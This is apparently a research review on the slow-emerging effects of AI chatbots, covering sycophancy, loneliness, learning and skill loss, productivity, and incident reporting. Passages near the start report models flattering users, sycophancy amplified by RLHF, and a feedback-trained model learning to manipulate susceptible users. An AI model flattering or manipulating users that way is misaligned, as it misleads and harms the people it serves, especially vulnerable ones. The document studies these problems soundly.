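There is evidence that people sometimes rate answers highly for the wrong reasons. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people preferred answers that agreed with them and judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which 11 models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. The same test found that the human preference datasets used for training reward this kind of flattery.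 According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), earlier research found that some forms of sycophancy become stronger after RLHF, possibly because raters favour agreement. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known suspected case.

Training on approval can also concentrate harm on a few people. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) cites an experiment by Williams and colleagues in which a model trained on user feedback learned to target susceptible users when it could see their traits, and reports a similar result from its own training experiments. If a model treats most users well and manipulates a few who rate it highly as a result, its average rating will not reveal the manipulation.

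Kirk and colleagues suggest that training on people's first impressions may help explain why chatbots have become more sociable. They scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour and found that it rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. In their trial, a moderately warm version was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while the warmest version put people off. The typical 2025 model was somewhat less warm than the most engaging version. This fits their explanation, but developers may also have made their models friendlier on purpose, and the trial did not test why commercial models became more sociable.

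A test in *Who's in Charge?* gives some reason to doubt that current training makes things steadily worse. The test examined whether a *preference model*, a reward model of the kind Anthropic uses in training, gives higher scores to answers that could distort users' beliefs, judgments or actions. The researchers generated 360 prompts designed to provoke such answers, collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and picked the one that the preference model scored highest. The share of distorting answers was hardly different from the share when picking at random. It would have been much higher if the preference model had favoured those answers.

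Anthropic had trained this preference model to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, so it didn't just reproduce users' thumbs ratings. That may be why it lacked the bias that the ratings suggest. But it didn't discourage distorting answers, so training on it would probably leave them about as common as before. The prompts were artificial, and the AI that classified the answers sometimes gave similar ones different labels. The result weakens the claim that training on human preferences must increase delayed harm, but doesn't show that such training is safe. It covers only one company's preference model, and other developers may rely more heavily on raw approval.

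### Asking the same people again

One remedy is to ask users to rate an answer again after they have acted on it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that does this. When someone asks a chatbot about one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, the extension prompts them for a rating. If an email on the same topic with similar wording later arrives, the extension shows them the old conversation and prompts them for a new rating.

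Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Their trust in the answer changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. When ratings of accuracy and clarity changed, they also mostly fell. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed. Another raised a rating after reading several papers on the subject.

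Only eight people supplied the ratings, too few to show how often people change their minds, and one or two unusually critical participants could account for much of the decline. Trust was the only one of the five qualities for which the average change was statistically significant, and only just (P = 0.045). Being asked repeatedly also made at least one participant more sceptical of the chatbot's praise. Gebreegziabher and colleagues add that they can't separate better judgment from *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think after an event that one should have seen it coming.

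People's ratings can also change for no apparent reason. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* cites two 2026 studies suggesting that some variation in feedback comes from people judging differently on different occasions. To allow for this, a developer could ask a random group of users for a second rating before they are likely to have experienced any outcome. It could then subtract the change in that group's ratings from the change among users who know how things turned out.

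A second rating can also be compared with something other than the user's opinion. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes an experiment that records whether people approve of a chatbot's feedback on their writing and measures the quality of the finished text. This comparison works for tasks whose results someone else can assess soon afterwards.

The timing of the second question matters as much as asking it. In Gebreegziabher and colleagues' example of how BITE works, a student plans a holiday with ChatGPT, and the extension asks for a new rating when the booking confirmation arrives. By then she has paid for the trip but hasn't taken it. If BITE had covered insurance, it would probably have asked the woman for her second rating when the insurer confirmed the cancellation, a year before the flood.

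## What do longer studies find about chatbots and wellbeing?

Studies of chatbot users' wellbeing have lasted from a few minutes to a year, and their results don't quite agree on whether chatbots make people feel better or worse. A single conversation tends to ease loneliness, trials of three or four weeks find almost no average change, and year-long surveys find some signs that people who use chatbots for company end up slightly worse off. But the longer studies also make different comparisons, so time may not explain the difference in results.

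### One conversation

*Living with AI Companions* cites several studies suggesting that companion chatbots reduce loneliness and help people feel heard, including *AI companions reduce loneliness* by De Freitas and colleagues (2026). Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found a brief lift in mood after chats with warm chatbots.

A developer would see this relief clearly. Someone who feels lonely at midnight and better ten minutes later has good reason to click thumbs-up and come back the next night. The developer's data don't show whether that person would otherwise have lain awake or called their sister.

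### Two to four weeks of daily use

Chatbots look less helpful when compared with another person. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) studied 296 students in their first semester of university, when many know nobody. For two weeks, the students chatted with Sam, a chatbot designed to be highly supportive, chatted with a randomly chosen fellow first-year, or wrote a short journal entry. Chatting with Sam did not bring the same psychological benefits as chatting with a fellow student, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

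Talking to Sam could still be better for a student than talking to nobody. But a student who talks to a chatbot instead of the person across the corridor may be worse off. An A/B test of two chatbot versions would not show this kind of loss, because it would affect both groups.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Of these, 155 (85%) finished, and dropout was similar in both groups. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or social health.

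After one week and after two, the Replika group reported more need for company, support or someone to talk to (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale in the first week). By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. A two-week trial would have ended with this difference among its findings, although it may have been temporary or, because there were so many comparisons, partly due to chance.

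Guingrich and Graziano found that participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also thought it had helped their relationships more, but found no link between seeing it as humanlike and scores on an 18-question scale of social health. A developer who only asked users whether the app had helped would have heard more favorable answers from those who saw it as more humanlike.

The lack of an overall effect is weak evidence, because the trial had fewer than 80 people in each group and could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The trial by Kirk and colleagues was more than ten times as large, but it had no group that spent the month without a chatbot.

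The same gap limits *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked the 981 participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely (a coefficient of −0.02 on a scale of 1 to 4) and socialised slightly less (−0.02 on a scale of 0 to 5). Since everyone had a chatbot, the trial can't show that the chatbot caused either change, and Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

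People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier than their starting scores would predict. They also socialised less and were more dependent on it. But they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led some of them to use it more. A man whose marriage is breaking up, for example, may become lonelier and so talk to ChatGPT for twenty minutes a day instead of five.

The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are better evidence about cause, though these effects were tiny too. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own (a coefficient of 0.03), similar to the small disadvantage Kirk and colleagues found for emotional conversations. Voice users were slightly less lonely than text users after the analysis adjusted for time spent talking, but that adjustment undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. Voice users talked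 for longer, so the adjusted analysis in effect compares unusually talkative text users with less talkative voice users, who may be different sorts of people.

### Two weeks without AI

Trials of companionship test an uncommon use of general-purpose chatbots. Anthropic found that 2.9% of conversations on Claude.ai were about emotional or personal needs, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. Any effect chatbots have on most people's wellbeing probably comes from help with everyday tasks such as recipes, emails and homework.

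In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 people to stop for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked the websites of the common assistants. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection.

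Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, which is a small effect. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had stopped for two weeks would be less lonely about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if stopping did nothing. The two-week group also met people in person more often (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more supported (0.10). Mood, broader wellbeing and working hours did not change significantly.

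Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small exchanges with other people. Some participants asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues when they couldn't use ChatGPT. But only 8% of the two-week group's written answers mentioned turning to people for things they would have asked an AI, and 42% described little or no change in their social lives.

Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone was free to use AI again, people who had stopped for two weeks felt more competent and more in control of their own choices than those who had not, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. Neither difference had been significant on the last day without AI. The difference in loneliness grew from 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations, but that increase is well within the margin of error.

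Loneliness also fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but how many minutes they used it each day made no difference. If AI changes people's habits gradually over years, a month-long trial with new users would miss most of the effect. But people chose when to open their accounts, and those who joined in 2023 may differ in other ways from those who joined in 2026.

This experiment is the best evidence so far that everyday AI use itself makes people slightly lonelier, because chance decided who stopped for longer. It still has several weaknesses:

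- The groups lost different numbers of people. 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If those who left the one-day group were busy seeing friends, the people remaining in it would be lonelier than the whole group, and stopping would look more beneficial than it was.
- Everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample probably leaves out the people who rely on it most.
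- Participants knew what they had given up. Someone who has kept a difficult resolution for two weeks, and earned $80 for it, may feel better whatever the resolution was.

The two-week group also reported using AI less after the experiment, but usage did not differ significantly between the groups in the records that some participants shared. A developer who measured success by return visits would count any such decline as a failure, even if these people were now less lonely.

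### Six months of Claude users

For *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March about how they were doing, surveyed 624 of them again in September, and compared their answers with records of their use (Faisal, *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, 2026). Just under 70% said life was going well or very well, about the same as in the general public.

How much people used Claude.ai had almost no relationship with any of the four wellbeing measures, even among the heaviest users. People who said they used AI deliberately rather than out of habit scored higher on all four, with correlations ranging from 0.17 for life satisfaction to 0.36 for self-knowledge. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in life satisfaction, and even that may have nothing to do with AI. People who feel in control of their lives will probably report both deliberate AI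 use and higher satisfaction.

Life satisfaction barely changed over the six months. Participants' sense of their own capabilities fell by 0.09 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 points among those aged 18 to 24. Anthropic found that increased use of Claude did not explain the fall, and suggested that September, when many young people start a course or a job, may have played a part. A comparison group of similar people who didn't use AI would have helped to separate the two explanations, because any seasonal effect should have appeared in that group too.

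Only 28% of the original participants answered the second survey, which could have skewed the results considerably if those who dropped out fared differently from those who stayed. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher quoted by Faisal, objected that Anthropic had written its own questions when it would have been "fairly easy to employ psychometrically validated measures". The psychologist Christopher Ferguson noted the company's conflict of interest but said the results matched his own observations. Faisal also mentions a Harvard-led study in which daily AI users were 30% more likely to have moderate depression, but depressed people may turn to AI more often, so AI use didn't necessarily cause the depression.

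### A year of surveys

Surveying the same people repeatedly can help show whether chatbot use precedes loneliness or follows it. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months and found different results with two measures of loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people whose social use of chatbots increased tended to become lonelier. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

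Folk and Dunn suggest that lonely people may turn to chatbots, which then make them lonelier. But only the single question gave evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. The broader measure is more stable, so a real change might not show up in it within a year. The single question may equally have picked up a short-lived change. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

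*Living with AI Companions* has a similar problem with timing. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them (37%) again about a year later. Heavier social use at the start had no significant direct link with wellbeing at the end, but it had a faint indirect one. People who used chatbots more at the start tended to use them more a year later, and heavier users at that point had slightly lower wellbeing. Through this route, one standard deviation more use at the start was associated with wellbeing 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower.

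The researchers attribute most of the link to heavier users spending less time with other people in person. But they measured later chatbot use, time with people and later wellbeing in the same survey, so the order of events is unknown. Someone might have become unhappy first, then stopped seeing friends and turned to Character.AI.

The survey did find a change that a short study would miss. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots at the end, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. A developer who classified users by what they wanted in their first week would have been wrong about some of them a year later.

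An average can also hide opposite patterns. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a separate analysis of a one-time survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. On average, more intense use seemed to go with higher wellbeing, but among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, it went with lower wellbeing, especially if they had come for companionship. Here too, unhappiness could have led to the heavy use.

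### What a developer would have believed

| Length | Comparison | Average result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Warm or cold chatbot | Slightly better mood with the warm one | Kirk and colleagues |
| Two weeks | Chatbot or fellow student | Chatbot helped less | Li and colleagues |
| Two weeks | Two weeks or one day without AI | Loneliness 0.10 standard deviations lower after two weeks | Zhao and colleagues |
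| Three weeks | Replika or word games | No significant difference in loneliness | Guingrich and Graziano |
| Four weeks | Warm or cold chatbot | No clear difference in emotional or social health | Kirk and colleagues |
| Four weeks | The same people at the start | Very slightly less lonely | Fang and colleagues |
| Six months | The same people at the start | Life satisfaction steady, sense of capability slightly lower | Anthropic |
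| Twelve months | People whose social use changed by different amounts | Lonelier by one measure, no significant change by another | Folk and Dunn |
| Twelve months | Heavier and lighter companion users | Wellbeing very slightly lower, by an indirect route | *Living with AI Companions* |

The two experiments with the worst results for AI lasted only two weeks, and they compared it with a person or with not using it. The slightly longer trials compared a chatbot with puzzles, another chatbot or the same people a month earlier, and found little or no difference. Length alone therefore doesn't explain these results. The only studies longer than about a month are surveys, so nobody has yet tested whether a year of chatbot use causes more loneliness than a month does.

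A developer with one day of data would have believed that chatbots relieve loneliness, and might have started recommending them for it. With a month of data, the developer would have concluded that the chatbot made hardly any difference on average. The developer might also have worried about the heaviest users, without knowing whether their heavy use was a cause or a result of their loneliness.

After a year, the developer's belief would have depended on which question it had put in the survey. It might have decided that chatbots isolate people or that isolated people seek out chatbots, and in either case it would probably have lost touch with many of the people it first surveyed. The extra eleven months would have given it new suspicions without a reliable estimate of the effect. On present evidence, the one-month belief looks closest to the truth for an average user, though it leaves out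 the small rise in loneliness that the experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests.

An average effect too small for any individual to notice can still matter in a product with a billion users. Suppose that loneliness follows a normal distribution and that 10% of people are lonely enough to need help. If everyone's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations, that share would drop to about 8.4%. This calculation is only an illustration, because Zhao and colleagues' result can't simply be extended to everyone.

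An average effect near zero can also hide large effects on a few people. If a chatbot lowered the wellbeing of one user in 100 by one standard deviation and didn't affect anyone else, the average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group to detect that reliably, and the largest one here had 2,028 in total. An equally large benefit to one user in 100 would be just as hard to detect.

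## Which effects on skill, learning and productivity take time to appear?

People who use AI for a task usually do it better or faster immediately, but developers can rarely tell from their data whether those people also become more or less able to do it alone. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that usage records show tasks, conversations and outputs, but not whether users become more capable of the same work without help. A developer can therefore miss a loss of skill even if it happens within an hour, because the loss shows only when the person works without the AI.

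### Practice with AI, tests without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this, which took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students practised mathematics with a plain version of GPT-4, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. The trial covered about fifty classes and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The students then took a test without AI.

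KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with plain GPT-4 solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17% worse on the test. Students with a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems correctly and did about as well on the test as those without AI. A developer who saw only the practice scores would be right that the hint-giving version worked better than the plain one, but would wrongly conclude that both had taught students more than ordinary practice. Asking the students might not have corrected this mistake, because those who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

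The trial involved one school, one subject and a 2023 model, and the students had little time to learn how to study with a chatbot. They took the test soon after practising. The result shows that they learned less from those sessions, but it does not show that the gap lasted or that they lost any skill they already had.

Several later experiments had similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. AI improved their results at first, but when they then worked without it, they did worse and gave up more often. Fan adds that the harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Fan also describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which professional programmers used AI while learning an unfamiliar code library. They scored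 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and saved no significant time. In an experiment by Barcaui, students who had studied with a chatbot did worse on a surprise test 45 days later.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 210 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a topic such as gene editing and write an essay about it, and randomly assigned which students could use AI. Students with access did better on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. In the October 2026 version, they report that a smaller gain remained a week later. It lasted among students who used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them.

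| Experiment | Result while using AI | Later result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | 48% more practice problems solved | Test score 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, hints only | 127% more practice problems solved | No detectable difference |
| Shen and Tamkin | No significant time saved | Quiz score 17% lower |
| Contractor and Reyes | Essays rated higher | Score 0.25 standard deviations higher, with a smaller gain after a week |
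| Barcaui | Not given by Fan | Score 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |

How people use AI probably explains much of the disagreement. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, 44% of students with access used AI to explain difficult concepts and only 16% used it to draft answers. But the students chose how to use it, and those who ask for explanations may learn more anyway. The Turkish trial gives better evidence on this point, because students did not choose whether they got hints or answers.

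Fan cites research showing that practice that feels harder often produces more lasting learning, so users' ratings may favour the worse teacher. But making things harder doesn't always help. Fan also describes a semester-long trial with 329 students, in which students had about three times the odds of revising their work if the AI told them what to change than if it only gave them questions to reflect on.

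It is less clear whether the effects grow with time. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people were more accurate with AI but became no better at judging without it. Their accuracy on new items just after using AI declined from week to week. By contrast, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found that how long people used AI made no significant difference to the measured effect. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed students for seven weeks and concluded that lasting gains depend on how they practise afterwards. All the students had started with AI, so the study can't show whether AI itself had a lasting effect.

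### Eleven quarters of mathematics homework

Experiments with a few hundred students can't show what happens when millions use AI for years. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require manipulating a plot on the screen.

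After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems relative to graph problems gradually fell, by 27% over eleven quarters. It fell by 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students, with no detectable change among fifth graders. College students' response times did not fall this way in supervised placement tests, where they couldn't use AI.

Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at randomly assigned questions on material that students should have retained. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% in supervised tests and rose by 85% in unsupervised ones. If students would otherwise have got 70% of the word problems right, they would have got about 64% right under supervision and 81% without it. A developer or school with only the unsupervised scores would have seen what looked like strong progress.

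The fall under supervision is less certain than the change in study time. The estimate is based on 6,698 answers, and its 95% interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. The researchers also didn't know which students had used AI. They argue that no change in the curriculum or the student body would push supervised and unsupervised scores in opposite directions. But the two shifts could have separate causes. For example, students might have become worse at reading, which would lower their scores on word problems in supervised tests, while AI raised their unsupervised scores.

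If AI did cause the fall, a short study would probably have missed it, because the estimated decline was only 2.6% per quarter and accumulated over time. Part of the delay would then come from AI spreading gradually among students, rather than from the time it takes to affect each of them.

### A student experiment that ended with the assignment

In August 2026, OpenAI published an experiment with Bocconi University that measured only the assisted work. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,053 first-year students in class how to get more alumni to know about and buy the university's merchandise. The researchers randomly assigned each class to receive access to ChatGPT, a short training in causal reasoning, both or neither.

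In OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), ChatGPT raised students' scores by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, from 2.09 in the group that had neither ChatGPT nor reasoning training. The training did not raise scores, but it led students to propose a wider range of ideas. The graders' scoring guide gave no credit for this, and more unusual answers scored lower. The paper acknowledges that such a guide can overlook originality.

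The session lasted about 45 minutes. Afterwards, the students answered a survey about their attitudes and how they had worked, but they took no test without ChatGPT, then or later. Asirvatham and colleagues write that they "cannot say" whether students had acquired and retained knowledge or merely obtained a better answer. The high scores are good evidence that ChatGPT improved the students' work on the assignment, but in the Turkish trial, similarly good results during practice were followed by worse results on the test.

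OpenAI has begun to measure learning over longer periods. TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time* describes a trial lasting several months with nearly 20,000 students in Estonia. OpenAI says it will publish the results.

### Doctors who had grown used to AI

Experienced professionals could also lose skills they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to point out polyps on the screen during bowel examinations. The clinics then used the AI on some dates and not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

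Before the AI was introduced, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After it was introduced, the rate was 22.4% in 648 examinations they did without using it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The AI's developer could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from these clinics. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it, so an A/B test would have shown a gain of about 3 points. But both figures were lower than the 28.4% found before the clinics introduced AI. If using AI makes people worse at working without it, comparing the same people with and without AI exaggerates its benefit.

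The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors may have looked less carefully because they were busier, and the study had no record of how long they spent looking. The patients also differed somewhat between the periods, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

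A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI during colonoscopies. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
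|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The difference between the first and last periods was not statistically significant for either group. The inexperienced doctors did better while using AI, but adjusting for differences between patients removed almost all of that gain.

The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also counted only larger polyps, so they could have missed a decline in finding small ones. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which they cite, also found no fall in detection without AI. But doctors may improve with practice over such a long period, which could hide a loss.

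### When does a lost skill matter?

A decline in how well people perform without AI is harmful only if somebody still needs the skill. A translator who can no longer find words quickly in a paper dictionary has lost very little, but one who no longer notices when the AI has translated "not guilty" as "guilty" has lost the skill that made it safe to use. A developer would exaggerate the harm by counting every decline in unaided performance, and could miss it by looking only at assisted work.

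The economic model in *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) assumes that AI replaces intermediate skills, while basic knowledge and advanced expertise keep their value. People still need basic knowledge to direct and check AI, and advanced expertise to design and supervise complex systems. The model doesn't explain how people become experts without first learning the intermediate skills. Students may need to solve ordinary equations themselves, for example, because later topics build on that ability, even if no employer will ever pay them to do it.

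For a practising professional, the most useful comparison is between results before AI and results afterwards, with AI available as often as it will be in practice. If the Polish figures reflect a real effect of AI, patients were worse off after its introduction even on days when it was switched on (25.3%, compared with 28.4% before), though chance could explain this difference. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors did better with AI than before it, so a complete loss of their unaided skill would matter mainly when the system failed or was unavailable.

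### The productivity J-curve

Benefits can also take time to appear, because people may need to reorganise their work before AI helps them much. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the *productivity J-curve*, because on a graph the measured gain dips and then rises, like the letter J. A firm that adopts a technology with many uses, such as computers, has to retrain its staff and redesign how they work. This effort builds know-how that can raise output for years, but ordinary accounts record the cost and mostly leave out the know-how. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, when the firm is using that unrecorded know-how to produce more.

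Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units of work a month. For six months, ten of them do nothing but reorganise the firm around AI, so output falls to 90. After that, all 100 return to normal work and produce 115 units a month. The firm loses 60 units in the first six months, then gains 15 a month, so it breaks even after ten months. A developer who surveyed the firm after three months would hear that output had fallen by 10%. After eight months, monthly output would be 15% higher than before the reorganisation, but the firm would still be 30 units behind overall.

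The early signals here are slow first weeks, complaints and perhaps a cancelled subscription, which make the product look worse than it will prove to be. But a useless product can produce the same signals. Knowing how the lost time was spent would help distinguish the two cases. Time spent redesigning a procedure should end, while time spent correcting the AI's mistakes may continue for as long as the firm uses the AI.

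Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson based their argument on a model and on US data about earlier investments, such as computers and software. Their argument explains how a real gain can be invisible at first, but it doesn't show that every disappointing AI project will eventually produce one.

### Software developers a year later

Individual workers may also need time to learn to use AI well. *Measuring the impact of early 2025 AI* describes an experiment that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

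Contractor and Reyes note that the programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster and, although it had slowed them down, still believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. An AI developer that relied on users' opinions would therefore have concluded that the tool helped. METR (2025) considered the finding that people misjudge their own speed more robust than the finding that AI slowed them down.

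METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers took part, along with 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more).

The two results look like the slow start and later gain of a J-curve, but both are also consistent with no effect. The returning programmers had gained experience, but the AI tools had also improved, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. To measure the effect of experience, researchers would have to give new and practised users the same tools and similar tasks. Fan cites usage data suggesting that people get more out of AI as they gain experience with it. But people who got little out of AI may have stopped using it, so the data could mislead in the same way as mutual-fund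 records that leave out failed funds.

METR thinks its second experiment underestimated how much AI sped up programmers' work. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. One said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours". A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated that AI made work 6% faster overall and 12% faster on tasks for which the programmers had predicted a large gain. If the missing tasks were mostly of that kind, the true average gain was higher than METR measured.

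A programmer may refuse to work without AI because it saves a lot of time, or because working without it has become harder than it used to be. An AI developer would see a loyal customer in either case. One programmer said that doing too much "the old fashioned way" felt like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

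## What do incident reports miss, and when do they exaggerate?

Researchers needed experiments and surveys to detect small changes in skill and loneliness. Journalists, insurers and regulators rely more on incident reports, which describe cases where an AI system seems to have hurt someone. A harm is recorded only if someone notices it, attributes it to a model and thinks it worth reporting, and the record's keeper accepts the report. These four steps determine r in the coverage formula, the share of harms that people recognise and report once they have appeared. If half the harms that reached each step passed it, only 1 in 16 would be recorded.

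The case of the man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide met every condition for an incident report. His hallucinations were hard to overlook, he remembered asking ChatGPT, and the story was strange enough to make the news. The woman who cancelled her home insurance certainly noticed the flood, but she would probably blame her losses on the pipe rather than on the AI's advice.

When a model causes a small rise in a common condition, the second step fails however careful people are. Suppose 200 of a chatbot's 1,000 users would be lonely anyway, and the chatbot makes another 10 lonely. Nobody, including the users themselves, can tell which 10 of the 210 are lonely because of the chatbot. The record will show no cases if none of them blames the chatbot, and 210 cases, 21 times the true number, if all of them do. Encouraging people to report more would only move the count from 0 towards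 210. To estimate how many cases the chatbot caused, developers need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it.

Automated monitoring can't fully replace human reporters. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They add that companies may be unable to detect diffuse harms at all, and then depend entirely on reports from the people affected.

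The last step, recording the incident, depends on who keeps the record. The AI Incident Database accepts public submissions but relies mostly on press reports, and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, scans the news. A third collection, AIAAIC, defines an incident as a "sudden" event that becomes public, which, read literally, excludes every slow harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies.

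Complaints on social media over-represent problems that make good posts. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* points out that the flattery in ChatGPT's April 2025 update was easy to show in a funny or alarming screenshot. A less dramatic fault that affects a few people may never attract attention, even if it harms them more.

### How much goes unreported in medicine?

Doctors have reported suspected drug reactions for decades, so researchers can measure how many they fail to report. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) combined 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers looked intensively for reactions, for example in a hospital or general practice, and checked how many had reached the official reporting system. The median share missing was 94%, and it was still 85% in studies of a specific serious reaction to a specific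 drug.

At the median, each report stands for about 17 reactions. But in the middle half of the studies, 82% to 98% of reactions went unreported, so each report could stand for anywhere from 6 to 50. Multiplying a drug's reports by 17 could therefore be badly wrong in either direction. The studies could also count only the reactions that their own searches detected, so a reaction that nobody connected to a drug is missing from both the reports and the studies' counts.

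Even a severe and distinctive reaction can go unreported. In toxic epidermal necrolysis, large areas of skin blister and peel off, usually because of a medicine. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study that found 674 cases over six years, of which the national reporting programme had received reports of 4%. But at one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. The difference suggests that reporting depends heavily on local habits, as well as on how serious the harm is.

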